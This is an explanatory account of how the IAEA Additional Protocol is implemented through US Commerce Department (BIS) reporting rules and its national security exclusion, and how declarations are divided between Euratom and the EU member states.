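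| Uranium hard-rock mines | 2.a.(v) | AP-6 | None |
| Concentration plants | 2.a.(v) | AP-7 | AP-G |
| Holdings of impure uranium and thorium | 2.a.(vi) | AP-8 | AP-H |
| Imports and exports of impure uranium and thorium | 2.a.(vi) | AP-9 | AP-I |
| Material exempted from safeguards | 2.a.(vii) | AP-10 | AP-J |
| Waste no longer under safeguards (location; processing) | 2.a.(viii) | AP-11; AP-12 | AP-K; AP-L |
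| Exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material | 2.a.(ix) | AP-13 | AP-M |
| Imports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material | 2.a.(ix) | AP-14 | AP-N |
| Supplemental information | 2.b.(ii), 2.c | AP-15 | AP-O |
| Continuation sheet | None | AP-16 | AP-P |
| No changes | 3.b | AP-17 | AP-Q |

An organization that reports to BIS will never use most of these forms. The Commerce regulations require the general forms and those on research, manufacturing, hard-rock mining and imports. The NRC handles reports on stocks of uranium and thorium, exempted material, waste and exports. Some forms have no users, because BIS noted in 2023 that the United States had no nuclear material exempted from IAEA safeguards and no high-level waste on which safeguards had ended.

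Experience is probably part of the reason the Commerce Department, rather than a nuclear agency, collects these reports. By 2008 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spent more than seven years preparing chemical companies for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and escorting the inspectors. It planned to handle nuclear visits in a similar way.

### How a body decides whether it must report

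Manufacturers can look for their products on a list, and mining companies know whether they have a uranium mine. Reportable research is harder to identify because a project has no product yet and its leader may describe it in several ways. The government also has no register of privately funded research, so the researcher has to recognise that the rules cover the project.

Section 781.1 defines fuel-cycle research, and eCFR's *§ 783.1 Reporting requirements* lists the exemptions and specifies which form to use. These rules can be summarized as five questions.

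1. Is the work civil, and is it about developing a process or system in one of the seven fuel-cycle areas that the protocol lists? The wording of section 781.1 is "specifically related to any process or system development aspect", so a loose connection with nuclear power is not enough.
2. Does an exemption apply? Section 783.1 leaves out theoretical and basic scientific research, along with the medical, agricultural and other applications that the protocol exempts. It expressly keeps research on the safe operation of fuel-cycle equipment.
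3. Does the work involve nuclear material, meaning uranium, thorium or plutonium in nearly any form except ore? If so, these forms do not apply. The laboratory will usually be dealing with the NRC or an Agreement State about the material instead.
4. Does the US government fund, specifically authorise or control the work, or does somebody carry it out on the government's behalf? If so, the body reports it on Form AP-3.
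5. If there is no government link, does the work specifically concern enrichment, reprocessing, or the separation of elements from waste containing plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233? If so, the body reports it on Form AP-4. If not, it has nothing to report.

The last two questions reproduce the protocol's split between state-linked and private research. The protocol requires the state only to make "every reasonable effort" to give the IAEA information on private enrichment work. The regulation, however, uses the same words to require reports from privately and federally funded centrifuge laboratories, and it sets the same deadline for both.

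### Four projects at one university

Take an invented university with four projects, none of which uses nuclear material.

A university's chemical engineers have an Energy Department grant to develop a solvent process for reprocessing spent fuel, which they test on non-radioactive stand-ins. The definition in section 781.1 covers developing a reprocessing process, and the work is too applied for the basic research exemption. Because the federal government funds it, section 783.1(a)(1)(i) applies and the university files Form AP-3. The university would also file the form for federally funded development work on reactors, fuel fabrication or conversion.

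If a private investor pays a university's mechanical engineers to design a rotor for a uranium centrifuge and spin it empty, the university files form AP-4. The work falls under enrichment in section 781.1, and section 783.1(a)(1)(ii) covers private enrichment research. Form AP-3 doesn't apply because the project has no government link. The university may also have to file AP-5, since making centrifuge rotor tubes is a listed manufacturing activity. If a campus workshop makes the tubes, the university would do well to ask BIS whether a few prototypes count.

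A fuel company pays the materials scientists to find a better way of pressing fuel pellets, using cerium oxide in place of uranium oxide. The work meets the definition in section 781.1, which includes nuclear fuel fabrication, but it isn't reportable. Section 783.1(a)(1)(i) doesn't apply because the project has no government link, and fuel fabrication is not among the subjects in section 783.1(a)(1)(ii). If the scientists won a small federal grant for the same experiments, they would have to file an AP-3.

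The physicists use a federal grant to measure the structure of short-lived atomic nuclei. They are not developing any process or system, so the project does not meet the definition in section 781.1, and section 783.1(a)(1) exempts basic scientific research in any case. The federal grant makes no difference, because funding matters only for work that meets the definition.

Real projects can fall between these cases. If a reactor designer asked the physicists to measure how neutrons behave in one particular coolant, the work would look much less basic. The funding criterion can also be unclear. Section 783.1 refers to research funded by "the United States", which section 781.1 defines as a territory that includes "the several States". Read literally, this might cover a state university that spends its own state's appropriation. The title of Form AP-3 in the 2023 supporting statement refers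 to US government involvement, which suggests that only federal money counts. That is probably the right reading, but the regulation would be clearer if it used the same words.

For cases like these, an organisation can ask BIS for a written answer, which the regulations call an activity determination. Under eCFR's *§ 782.4 Assistance in determining your obligations*, the request must include a date, the organisation's name and address, a contact with a telephone number, and a description of the activity detailed enough for BIS to judge it. BIS replies in writing within ten business days. If the description is not detailed enough, BIS returns the request and says what is missing. An applicant who cannot supply some of the information can explain why.

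A university can also file a report and let BIS decide whether the protocol requires it. If BIS finds that the protocol requires none of the information, it sends back a notice explaining why it won't process the report, and keeps no record of the report except a copy of that notice. Over-reporting therefore takes some time but doesn't leave the university's research in a government file.

Both arrangements help people who already suspect that the rules apply to them. They do little for a professor who has never heard of the Additional Protocol and has no reason to think that the IAEA would be interested in an empty spinning tube. BIS and the NRC have tried to reach such people with seminars and publications, but it is hard to tell how well this works. BIS expected 129 organisations to report, and roughly 100 do. The first estimate might have been too high, or some organisations might not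 know they should report.

### One report through the year

Suppose the chemical engineers start their reprocessing project in March 2025, at a campus that has never reported. The university must send BIS an Initial Report by 31 January 2026, covering the calendar year in which the activity started, but it doesn't have to submit anything when the work begins.

The regulations make the owner, operator or senior management official of the location responsible for the report, not the professor. The university fills in forms AP-1 (certification), AP-2 (contact details) and AP-3 (research). AP-3 requires less information than a grant application. The protocol requires a general description and a location. According to BIS's 2008 bulletin, this means describing the project's objective, activities and level, such as theoretical analysis, experiment or demonstration. BIS uses check-boxes where it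 can and does not ask for results.

The university also names two kinds of contact. The report contact answers questions about the forms and should know what they contain, but need not have written or certified them. BIS calls the access contact when the IAEA wants to visit. Because the IAEA may give only a day's notice, BIS must be able to reach the access contact or an alternate at any hour. After the first report arrives, BIS assigns the location a permanent reporting code.

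BIS has fifteen weeks, from 31 January to 15 May, to combine the reports with what other agencies have collected, have those agencies review the draft, and submit the US declaration. If a project began in March 2025, the IAEA would learn of it in May 2026, fourteen months later. A short project could end before the IAEA knew about it. An earlier US deadline would not remove this delay, which comes mostly from the protocol's schedule of yearly updates covering the previous calendar year.

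If anything about the project has changed by the following January, the university sends an Annual Update Report on the same forms as before. It can include new activities at the same location in this update instead of filing a separate Initial Report. If only the certifying official and the dates have changed, it may send a No Changes Report, which is a single form. It must send one of the two reports each year while the work continues, because otherwise BIS could not tell whether the project was unchanged or the university had forgotten to report.

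Under Section 783.1, the university is supposed to use Form AP-16 for its No Changes Report. But in the list of forms that BIS gave the White House budget office in 2023, the No Changes Report is AP-17, and AP-16 is a continuation sheet. The error in the regulation is unlikely to do any harm, but it was still in the Code in August 2026.

When the project ends, the university reports this in a final Annual Update Report. It then has nothing more to report for that location unless something else there is reportable. Similarly, a company reports a closed-down mine only once. The reporting system never included mines that closed before 2008.

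If the university discovers an error or omission in its report, it has 30 calendar days to send an Amended Report, though it can leave a harmless typing error until the next update. It also has 30 calendar days to report a new contact person, a new address or a change of ownership. Changes of contact and ownership stay within the US government, which needs them to reach the right person before a visit.

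If the IAEA asks the United States to amplify or clarify something that came from the university's report, BIS writes to the university, which must answer on Form AP-15 within 15 calendar days of receiving the letter. An importer of listed equipment has to report only when BIS passes on a request from the IAEA, and then has 30 calendar days to do so on Form AP-14. Because the United States has 60 days to answer a request about imports, BIS has about 30 days of its own to find the firm, send the letter and check the reply. BIS can also write on its own initiative to check compliance, and the recipient again has 30 days to reply.

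Exporters must report more often under the NRC's rules. Their reports must reach BIS within 15 days of the end of each quarter, and the United States' own quarterly declaration is due 45 days after that deadline.

### Why existing records were not enough

American law requires BIS to explain why a company that already reports to several federal agencies needs to fill in another form. BIS goes through the existing records one at a time in its 2023 supporting statement.

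A site declaration has to cover every building on the site. Licensing records were the obvious place to start, but the design information questionnaire that a facility fills in when the IAEA selects it covers only the building that holds the nuclear material.

The federal government had three sources of information on mines. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics office, surveys the uranium industry for production figures and the number of operating and standby plants. BIS objects that the survey leaves out permanently closed mines. The Mine Safety and Health Administration collects the name, address and operating status of mines every quarter, but its data leave out mines that are abandoned, decommissioned or under environmental restoration. The NRC licenses only in-situ leach operations, which dissolve uranium underground and pump it out, so it has no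 information on open pits and deep mines. Most mines and mills are in Agreement States and report to the state government, whose files are not directly available to the federal government.

The gap in information about closed mines would hardly justify a yearly form for working mines, because the Commerce regulations require a company to report a closed mine only once. A better argument, which BIS leaves implicit, is that the declaration must also give each mine's capacity. The safety agency's records, as BIS describes them, do not include capacity, and the statistics office counts plants and adds up production. The government could perhaps have combined the two sources and written to a few companies for the rest, but with so few forms involved, it may well have been simpler to ask every mine directly.

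Records of uranium and thorium stocks had a different kind of gap. The NRC already kept inventories of source material that carries "foreign obligations", which are conditions that a supplier country attaches to its exports. Material without such conditions can move between plants without appearing in those inventories, but the protocol does not distinguish between the two.

Research was by far the largest gap. No agency collected information on fuel-cycle research that used no nuclear material and had no government funding. The Energy Department and the NRC had records of the research they had funded, but BIS judged that these would not fully meet the protocol's requirements. BIS doesn't say which details were missing, but one may be the building where the work is currently being done, as with the Ruritanian university.

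The justification for the new forms varies widely across the four cases. The government had no way to learn about private research except by asking. It already had most of the information it needed about mines, but this was spread across agencies that had collected it for other reasons and limited its scope accordingly.

### Twenty-two years of electronic filing

Commerce planned from early on to do all this online. In testimony that a Bureau of Industry and Security news list dates to 29 January 2004, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Peter Lichtenbaum told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the bureau had orders to develop a secure Additional Protocol Reporting System. The system would receive and process reports from industry and combine the information from all the agencies into the national declaration.

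When the regulations came out in 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a website, ap.gov, where companies could download the report forms. They had to return the forms by fax, post, courier or hand. BIS also manually processed the reports, drafted the declaration and delivered it to the IAEA.

On 29 December 2021, BIS proposed to make electronic filing compulsory, using a system it said it had already developed. Each reporting body would appoint an account administrator, who would register online and certify that the body complied with the regulations. BIS would check the administrator's credentials and send a link for setting a password. The administrator could then add colleagues, who could view, edit and submit reports. Reports would contain the same information as on paper, but users could copy entries from one report to another and update their own contact details. BIS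 expected the system to reduce errors and, once accounts were set up, to save a modest amount of time.

The proposal would also have deleted the instructions for reports about 2008, which no longer applied to anyone, and redefined the categories of mine to match the protocol's terms. It would have abolished the Amended Report because BIS had found that it generally could not get amendments through other agencies' review in time for the May declaration. Companies would have sent their corrections on Form AP-15 instead.

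Even if BIS had adopted all this, it would still have received many reports on paper. Electronic filing would have been compulsory only for reports under the Commerce regulations, which accounted for 115 of the 308 forms in 2019. Bodies that report under NRC rules could have kept filing by post, presumably because BIS has no authority to change the NRC's regulations. BIS would therefore have had to run both systems until those licensees chose to switch.

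The comment period closed on 14 February 2022. In its 2023 supporting statement, BIS wrote that it was still developing the system and expected the public to be able to use it by the end of 2024.

The Code of Federal Regulations does not reflect the change. The online text of section 783.1, current to 7 August 2026, still contains the instructions for 2008 and names AP-16 as the No Changes form. A copy of part 782 saved in September 2026 has the old wording on how to obtain paper forms. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked companies and universities on its *U.S. Additional Protocol* page to mail completed forms to Room 4515 at the Commerce Department in Washington. BIS may have built the system and be waiting for the rule, or it may already let some companies use it, but its public instructions mention neither.

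## What the United States withholds for national security

Before BIS submits the US declaration, other agencies can remove any entry that would expose sensitive government work. They get this power from Article 1.b of the US protocol, the national security exclusion.

### What Article 1.b allows

Under Article 1.b, the United States may decline to apply the protocol wherever it decides that doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. This exclusion affects declarations as well as inspections. *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee report that recommended ratification, explains that for most purposes the IAEA can visit only places the United States has declared, so leaving a place out of the declaration also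 keeps inspectors away from it. The main exception is Article 5.c, which lets the IAEA ask to take environmental samples at any location in the country. The United States intends to refuse if such a visit would expose protected work.

Nobody outside the US government can contest these decisions. Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on 30 April 2002 that they were a "unilateral prerogative" that the United States would not have to justify to anyone, and that it would make "full and repeated use" of its rights.

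Brill's letter also limits US declarations to unclassified activities that the government can open to inspectors far enough for them to verify what it has declared. This can exclude activities that are not themselves secret. Suppose a company makes ordinary reactor parts in a building where another team works on a classified defence contract. If inspectors could not see the parts without also seeing the defence work, the government would leave both out of the declaration. Brill warned that the exclusion might cover some activities within the civil nuclear programme.

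ElBaradei did not reply, and the United States had not asked him to. Committee staff who raised the letter with IAEA officials in Washington and Vienna saw no sign of a negative reaction. This does not amount to agreement, but the IAEA has known the American position since before the protocol took effect.

It is harder to establish what makes an activity's significance "direct", because the government's principles for using the exclusion are in a classified study. Senators saw the study, but companies and the public have to rely on remarks such as those of Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Brooks told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the exclusion was not a "national inconvenience exemption" and would not spare anyone the trouble of filling in a form.

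### What Congress added

Article 1.b gives the government a right that it could choose not to use. The Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 took away much of that choice. In the findings that open the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* chapter, Congress stated that the United States will neither declare nor open to inspection anything of direct national security significance, and that it will follow the principles in Brill's letter. Findings usually explain a law without commanding anything. The commands come later, in section 8161 of title 22, the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title:

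- The government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department location of direct national security significance, or let the IAEA inspect it.
- It may not give the IAEA information of direct national security significance about any place associated with the two departments' activities.
- Nothing in the chapter permits it to disclose restricted data, a category under the Atomic Energy Act that includes the design and manufacture of atomic weapons.
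- Nothing in the Act permits it to disclose other classified information.

The first of these does not cover every location that the two departments own. The Energy Department can include a laboratory in the declaration if it judges that the laboratory lacks direct national security significance. If it judges otherwise, the law seems to rule out an option that Article 1.c of the protocol allows, which is to declare a sensitive place and use managed access to shield the secret parts during a visit. The Senate had this option in mind in 2004, when it required security training at declared locations of direct national security significance. Since 2006 the two departments should have no such declared locations, unless "location" can mean a single building or room. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how finely a department draws the boundaries of its locations.

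### Environmental sampling

Environmental sampling means collecting dust, soil, water or plants and testing them for traces of nuclear work. It can reveal undeclared activity, which makes it valuable to the IAEA and worrying to a country with nuclear weapons. The protocol provides for sampling at a specific location and over a wide area. The IAEA may not propose wide-area sampling until its Board of Governors has approved the technique, and the Board had not done so when the Senate voted.

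Sections 8152 and 8153 of the U.S. Code forbid both kinds in the United States unless the president makes three findings about the particular proposal and reports them to congressional committees:

1. The sampling is necessary to increase the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state.
2. It will not give the IAEA access to locations, activities or information of direct national security significance.
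3. The United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA about its request, or has itself asked for the sampling.

Under the first finding, the IAEA cannot take samples in Ohio merely to learn what is happening there. The president would have to conclude that the sampling was necessary for detecting something in another country, perhaps because inspectors needed to test a method before using it abroad.

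Under Section 8154, sampling also does not count as necessary just because it would set a good example or build political support for sampling elsewhere. This is in tension with the findings at the start of the Act, where Congress argued that American participation might encourage other countries to conclude protocols of their own. Congress was evidently willing to require declarations from companies to set an example, but not to let inspectors take samples for that reason.

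Even without the statute, there would be little sampling. Brill had already told the IAEA that the United States would refuse location-specific sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected agencies to agree to wide-area sampling only if they were certain it would reveal nothing sensitive, and doubted they could ever be that certain.

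### The yearly review

The agencies review the draft declaration once a year, between the companies' deadline of 31 January and the IAEA's of 15 May.

1. Companies and universities send their reports to BIS, leaving out classified information. Lichtenbaum (2004), in *Commerce Department Role in Implementing the U.S. Additional Protocol*, described this instruction and several of the later steps to senators.
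2. BIS compiles the draft declaration.
3. Agencies with a security interest go through the draft and identify what the exclusion covers. BIS was developing an electronic tool for marking these entries. According to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the affected department or agency alone decides whether to use the exclusion, so the others cannot outvote it.
4. At least 60 days before the declaration goes to the IAEA, the president sends Congress a list of the entries to be added or removed, with reasons. The president must also certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each entry, and that measures are in place to protect sensitive information during an inspection.
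5. BIS submits what remains to the IAEA.

The third step can exclude purely commercial work from the declaration. Lichtenbaum's example was equipment manufacturing at the same location as an unrelated secret programme, where even the company's name and address might reveal sensitive information. The right to exclude belongs to the government, so the manufacturer cannot use it as a reason not to report.

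The fourth step leaves agencies less time than the fifteen weeks between the two deadlines. Sixty days before 15 May is 16 March, so if the yearly update counts as a revision of the declaration, which is the natural reading of section 8172, agencies have only about six weeks to examine new entries. In 2004 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee decided against requiring 60 days' notice of new locations because the list might not be final until shortly before it was due, but Congress put the 60 days into the statute two years later.

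Congress does not necessarily learn from these lists why an activity was withheld. Section 8173 requires the president to give reasons for each entry that the president intends to declare or remove. It does not require reasons for an activity that agencies exclude when they first see it, because that activity was never in the declaration.

This arrangement affects corrections most, because they need the same clearance as the original entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had found that corrections generally missed the May declaration, and it added in 2021 that sending them to the IAEA separately afterwards was not practical. The IAEA would presumably keep the wrong entry until the next year's declaration replaced it.

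An incorrect address or production scale in a declaration might conflict with what the IAEA has learned elsewhere and give it grounds to ask for a visit. The IAEA has no list of what the United States has excluded. If the declaration doesn't match its information, the IAEA cannot tell from the documents whether a company made a mistake, a correction was delayed in Washington, or an agency removed something on purpose. It can ask, but the United States does not have to explain an exclusion.

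### How one laboratory prepared

Idaho National Laboratory is the Energy Department's lead laboratory for nuclear energy, and it also works on national and homeland security. In July 2009, two of its staff described its preparations in *Lessons Learned at the Idaho National Laboratory for the Entry into Force* (Joe and Hoiland, 2009). They explained that most of the laboratory's research concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, and that the exclusion did not cover most of that research. The laboratory therefore had to work out what to declare project by project.

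It used its financial or project-tracking system as a first filter. This was helpful but crude, since the records showed only one moment in time and did not always describe a project as its scientists understood it. Technical reviewers then had to decide which projects met the protocol's definitions. A principal investigator might insist that a project was basic science, and so exempt, while the reviewer considered it applied research. Joe and Hoiland treat some of these cases as matters of expert opinion. They found that lawyers, engineers and scientists tended to read the same article differently, and that people's political beliefs about the IAEA could influence how much they thought it reasonable to declare. They advised involving people with different backgrounds. They also had to persuade researchers who feared that a declaration would make them lose a competitive advantage.

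A separate team reviewed the material for security, and the laboratory had to coordinate with the people responsible for counterintelligence, export control and foreign visitors. Staff also needed to know what was already public, because the IAEA searches the open literature for research that a state may have failed to declare. Even an honest declaration can look wrong in such a search, because it describes activities as of a set date, while a published paper may describe work from another time.

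For a visit, the laboratory relied heavily on maps. Joe and Hoiland recommend drawing them precisely enough that only the area with the declarable activity is open to inspectors, marking everything else "off limits", and walking through the area beforehand. This lets civil and sensitive work share a campus without the government having to withhold all of it. They also recommend keeping records from year to year of what the laboratory decided to declare and leave out, since new staff will face the same questions.

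The paper covers preparation, and its authors had little way of knowing whether they had drawn the lines in the right places, because they did not know what other laboratories or countries were declaring and had had few chances to hear from the IAEA what it found useful. They give no figures for projects declared or withheld, but their account suggests that the exclusion was the smaller part of the job at a mixed laboratory. Most of the difficulty they describe was in deciding what counted as declarable research, which a university with no secrets also has to do.

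### The dispute over the exclusion

Supporters of the protocol in the Senate regarded the exclusion in Article 1.b as necessary for ratification. Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called it "crucial" to American acceptance. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, called it a "trump card" that the United States would always hold. John Warner and Carl Levin, who led the Armed Services Committee, wrote that the exclusion and managed access together met their security concerns. The claim that ratification depended on the exclusion can't be tested, but it is plausible. The senators' conditions were largely meant to ensure that agencies would be ready to use the exclusion and protect sensitive places. They worried, for example, that the government had carried out only ten vulnerability assessments at Energy Department facilities, using assumptions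 that officials admitted were out of date.

The other main defence is that the United States did not have to join. The U.S. Code describes its participation as "completely voluntary". It joined to show other countries that the protocol would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. President Johnson made a similar offer in 1967, which according to Powell was critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the NPT. Brooks believed that fewer states would have accepted their own protocols if the United States had not accepted a comprehensive one.

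The objection is that if a state alone decides what to withhold, nobody can check whether its declaration is complete. The clearest statement of this point in the Senate record comes from the administration, which was defending the exclusion. It told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that implementation in nuclear-weapon states was not meant to let the IAEA verify completeness, because such states have extensive nuclear activities that they need not declare. The committee agreed that American declarations would always be incomplete. ElBaradei wrote in *The Economist* in October 2003 that reluctance by one party to fulfil its obligations "breeds reluctance in others". He was complaining about states that had been slow to conclude protocols, so he was hardly a critic of Article 1.b, but a critic could use his argument.

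Both sides can therefore agree that the declaration is incomplete but disagree about whether this matters. It matters little for the protocol's central purpose, because the IAEA is looking for secret weapons programmes in countries that have promised not to have one, and it already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons.

The national security exclusion matters for the claim that civil industry bears equal burdens, because it can remove civil activities under principles that other countries cannot read. Congress also stated in the Act that American civil activities would be open to the same inspections as those of non-nuclear-weapon states, yet the administration assured senators that an inspection was very unlikely. From 1993 until the Senate's report in 2004, every IAEA inspection in the United States took place at the US government's request. Biden, who strongly favoured ratification,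 conceded that the older safeguards agreement was "more symbolic than real". The claim of equal burdens therefore holds up reasonably well for paperwork but rather badly for inspections. An American graphite maker may fill in much the same form as a German one, but it has less reason to expect an inspection.

Brooks testified in 2004 that the United States was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states to have accepted all of the model text. The United Kingdom, for instance, accepted a limited version of the article on wide-area sampling, under which it may allow such sampling if the aim is to detect covert activities in non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States accepted the full article, but section 8152 then imposed much the same condition through domestic law, so the broader American text makes little practical difference on this point.

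Non-nuclear-weapon states with full NPT safeguards have no such exclusion. They can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, maintain safety or withhold information that would help others build weapons, but they still have to declare the place. If the IAEA discovers an undeclared enrichment laboratory in Japan, the Japanese government has to account for it. If the laboratory were in the United States, the government could reply that it falls under Article 1.b, and the IAEA would have no right to challenge that claim.

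## How Euratom and the EU member states divide the work

The IAEA receives two sets of declarations about a country such as Spain, one from the national government and one from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose safeguards the European Commission runs. The protocol does not give anyone the job of combining everything into one document, which the Commerce Department does in the United States.

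The reason is that the Commission has made rules on nuclear accounts since 1959, before the protocol existed, and operators report to it directly instead of through their own government (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)*, 2023). Under the 2005 rules, as summarized in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302*, an operator declares every month all the nuclear material that has entered or left its installation, and once a year it takes stock of everything it holds.

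This supervision covers nuclear material and very little else. A firm that makes centrifuge rotors has no material accounts to send, and neither does a university department that designs a reactor on a computer. National governments fund research, license exports and approve energy plans, so they already have information on these subjects or are better placed than Euratom to get it.

The parties to Additional Protocol 1999/188/Euratom, the version for EU states without nuclear weapons, are the IAEA, the Community and the states themselves. Thirteen states signed it in Vienna on 22 September 1998, and France and the United Kingdom signed separate protocols. Under Article 17, the protocol could enter into force only after the Community and each state had given written notice that their own legal requirements were met, so one unfinished national procedure could delay it for all of them. It took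 effect on 30 April 2004, more than five and a half years after the signing. The underlying safeguards agreement now covers 26 states, every EU member except France, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025).

### Who declares what

Article 2 assigns each part of the declaration to the state, to the Community or to both.

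| Article | Information | Who declares it | Who has the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a)(i) | State-linked research without nuclear material | State | Universities, companies, funding bodies |
| 2(a)(ii) | Extra operating data agreed with the IAEA | State | Plant operators |
| 2(a)(iii) | Buildings on sites | State and Community | Plant operators and their neighbours |
| 2(a)(iv) | Annex I manufacturing and construction | State | Manufacturers |
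| 2(a)(v) | Uranium mines, uranium and thorium concentration plants | Community | Mine and plant operators |
| 2(a)(vi) | Impure uranium and thorium: stocks, exports, imports | Community | Holders and traders |
| 2(a)(vii) | Material exempted from safeguards | Community | Holders |
| 2(a)(viii) | Waste no longer under IAEA safeguards | State and Community | Waste operators |
| 2(a)(ix) | Exports of Annex II equipment and material, confirmation of imports | State | Exporters and importers |
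| 2(a)(x) | Ten-year fuel cycle plans | State | Ministries |
| 2(b)(i) | Private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste | State (every reasonable effort) | Universities and companies |
| 2(b)(ii) | Activities near a site, if the IAEA asks | State (every reasonable effort) | Whoever is there |

The Community declares information that it already has, or nearly has, from its material accounts. Ruritania's government had to ask a foundry about its exempted depleted uranium. An EU foundry would still have to account for such metal to the Commission, because an IAEA exemption does not take material out of the Euratom system. For example, operators in a country that joins the EU have to include previously exempted material in their opening inventory.

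The protocol applies its ten-tonne threshold for small stocks of impure uranium to "the States as a whole", so two countries with six tonnes each in small lots exceed it together, though neither would alone. Only the Community can add up stocks across countries. The drawback is that the IAEA gets a European total that doesn't show which country the uranium is in.

The Commission's rules may not cover every holder, however. Its regulation excludes holders of mineral materials other than ores, "and related processed substances", if they use them for non-nuclear purposes. The protocol exempts material for non-nuclear use only once it is in its final form. A ceramics maker with twelve tonnes of uranium in a half-processed mineral could conceivably have no report to file, even though the Community would have to declare the stock. Whether this ever happens depends on when a processed mineral starts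 to count as source material, and firms near that boundary would do well to ask.

Article 2 covers only exports that leave the Community, so it would miss a shipment of reactor equipment from one member state to another. Annex III of the protocol therefore requires the Community to report internal transfers of impure uranium and thorium, and the states to report internal transfers of Annex II equipment. The states have the harder task because goods moving within the EU don't pass through customs, so the exporter may be an authority's only source of information.

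The annex also covers the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which has sites in several countries. At these sites, the Community does everything the protocol requires of a state, in collaboration with the host country where appropriate.

Visits are divided in roughly the same way, between those involving material and all others. The state is always responsible for giving the IAEA access. But the IAEA notifies both the state and the Community before it visits a site, a mine or a holder of impure uranium, and Commission inspectors may come along. Before a visit to a university laboratory or a rotor factory outside a site, it has to notify only the state.

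### Side letters

A country with no reactors and two or three relevant laboratories may not want to run its own system for collecting declarations. Annex III lets a state entrust the Commission with implementing "certain provisions" that are otherwise the state's responsibility. The state notifies the other parties in a side letter, and the Commission informs them that it accepts. Countries that have done this are known as side-letter states.

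The words "certain provisions" suggest that a state can hand over some tasks and keep others, such as the quarterly declaration of exports. The protocol does not list the side-letter states, because each makes its choice by letter, possibly long after the treaty was printed. A manufacturer therefore can't tell from the protocol in the EU's Official Journal who will declare its work to the IAEA.

The annex limits a side letter's effect to the implementation of the protocol and leaves the "competences and responsibilities" of both sides unchanged. This seems to mean that the state remains responsible for its declarations even though the Commission handles the paperwork. If the Commission sends the IAEA an incomplete list of manufacturers for a side-letter state, the state still has to provide the missing entry. The letter also gives the Commission no obvious new power over the manufacturers,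 because they aren't parties to it and the Euratom regulation applies only to people who set up or operate installations for nuclear material.

### An operator describes its site

A hypothetical company runs a fuel fabrication plant in an EU state without nuclear weapons. Its grounds also contain a canteen, a training centre, and a workshop that the company rents to a private maker of centrifuge parts.

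The company already sends the Commission its monthly accounts and a long questionnaire about the plant's layout and processes. The site description is a separate document. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005) presents it as a response to the protocol, along with advance notices of waste processing and reports on where certain conditioned waste has been moved. That regulation applied from 20 March 2005, but the states and the Community had to submit their first declarations to the IAEA by late October 2004, 180 days after the protocol took effect. Operators must therefore have provided the first site descriptions under national rules or voluntarily.

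Under the current regulation, which keeps most of the 2005 procedure, the work goes as follows.

1. The state and the Community agree where the boundary of the site runs. The rented workshop falls inside it, because a site includes co-located buildings where the state has identified Annex I manufacturing.
2. The state designates a site representative, which can be a person, a company or another body. Here it would probably be the fuel company.
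3. The representative collects a description of every building and a map, and sends them to the Commission by 1 April.
4. The Commission may ask for further details, which it must receive within 15 days.
5. The state and the Community owe the IAEA the updated declaration by 15 May.

That leaves about six weeks between the representative's deadline and the IAEA's. A question from the Commission could take up two of those weeks. The US government has more than twice as long, though it needs some of that time for the security review.

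Under the regulation, the representative is responsible for collecting the information and sending it on time. The plant operator is responsible for its accuracy and completeness, except for buildings that involve no nuclear material, which are the member state's responsibility. At a fuel company's site, for example, the government is responsible for errors in the entry for the canteen or the centrifuge workshop, even though the company collected the information.

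This is fair to the fuel company, which can hardly vouch for its tenant. But the representative must meet a deadline and has no evident power to make the tenant answer, since a maker of centrifuge parts that has no nuclear material is not an operator under the regulation. That power has to come from national law or a clause in the lease. A government that relies on the Euratom regulation for its site descriptions could easily overlook this, because the regulation works well for every building that the plant operator controls.

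### A university reports a research project

Suppose chemical engineers at a university in the same country are developing a solvent process for reprocessing spent fuel and testing it on non-radioactive substitutes. They have no nuclear material, so the Euratom regulation doesn't apply to them. They have to report only if a national law requires it, and the protocol lets each state decide what law to pass, which office collects the reports and what form to use.

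Finland collects the information itself and already has a specialist body, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK). In a state like that, a university's report stays in the country until the government sends its declaration to the IAEA. In a side-letter state that has handed over the research provisions, the Commission would send the declaration instead. The professor may notice little difference, because in both countries somebody has to find the project, explain the rules and be able to insist on a reply, and that power must come from national law. The side letter saves the government the final step of sending the declaration, which is not the step that takes the most work for a country with three laboratories.

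This research is scattered and mostly unlicensed, as Germany warned during the negotiations. A government that collects declarations itself can at least build a list of likely laboratories over the years, but a side-letter state risks having no office responsible for keeping one.

Who pays for the engineers' project matters more than it does in the United States, because there are more possible payers.

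Their own government has the strict duty if it funds the project itself, and the softer one if a private investor does.

If the money comes from a ministry in another member state, both countries have something to declare. The protocol covers research that a state funds "anywhere", so the funding government has the strict duty and may have to question a university in a country where it has no authority. The host government has the softer duty, because the work takes place in its territory but without its funding. If the project were about fuel fabrication, the host government would not have to declare it.

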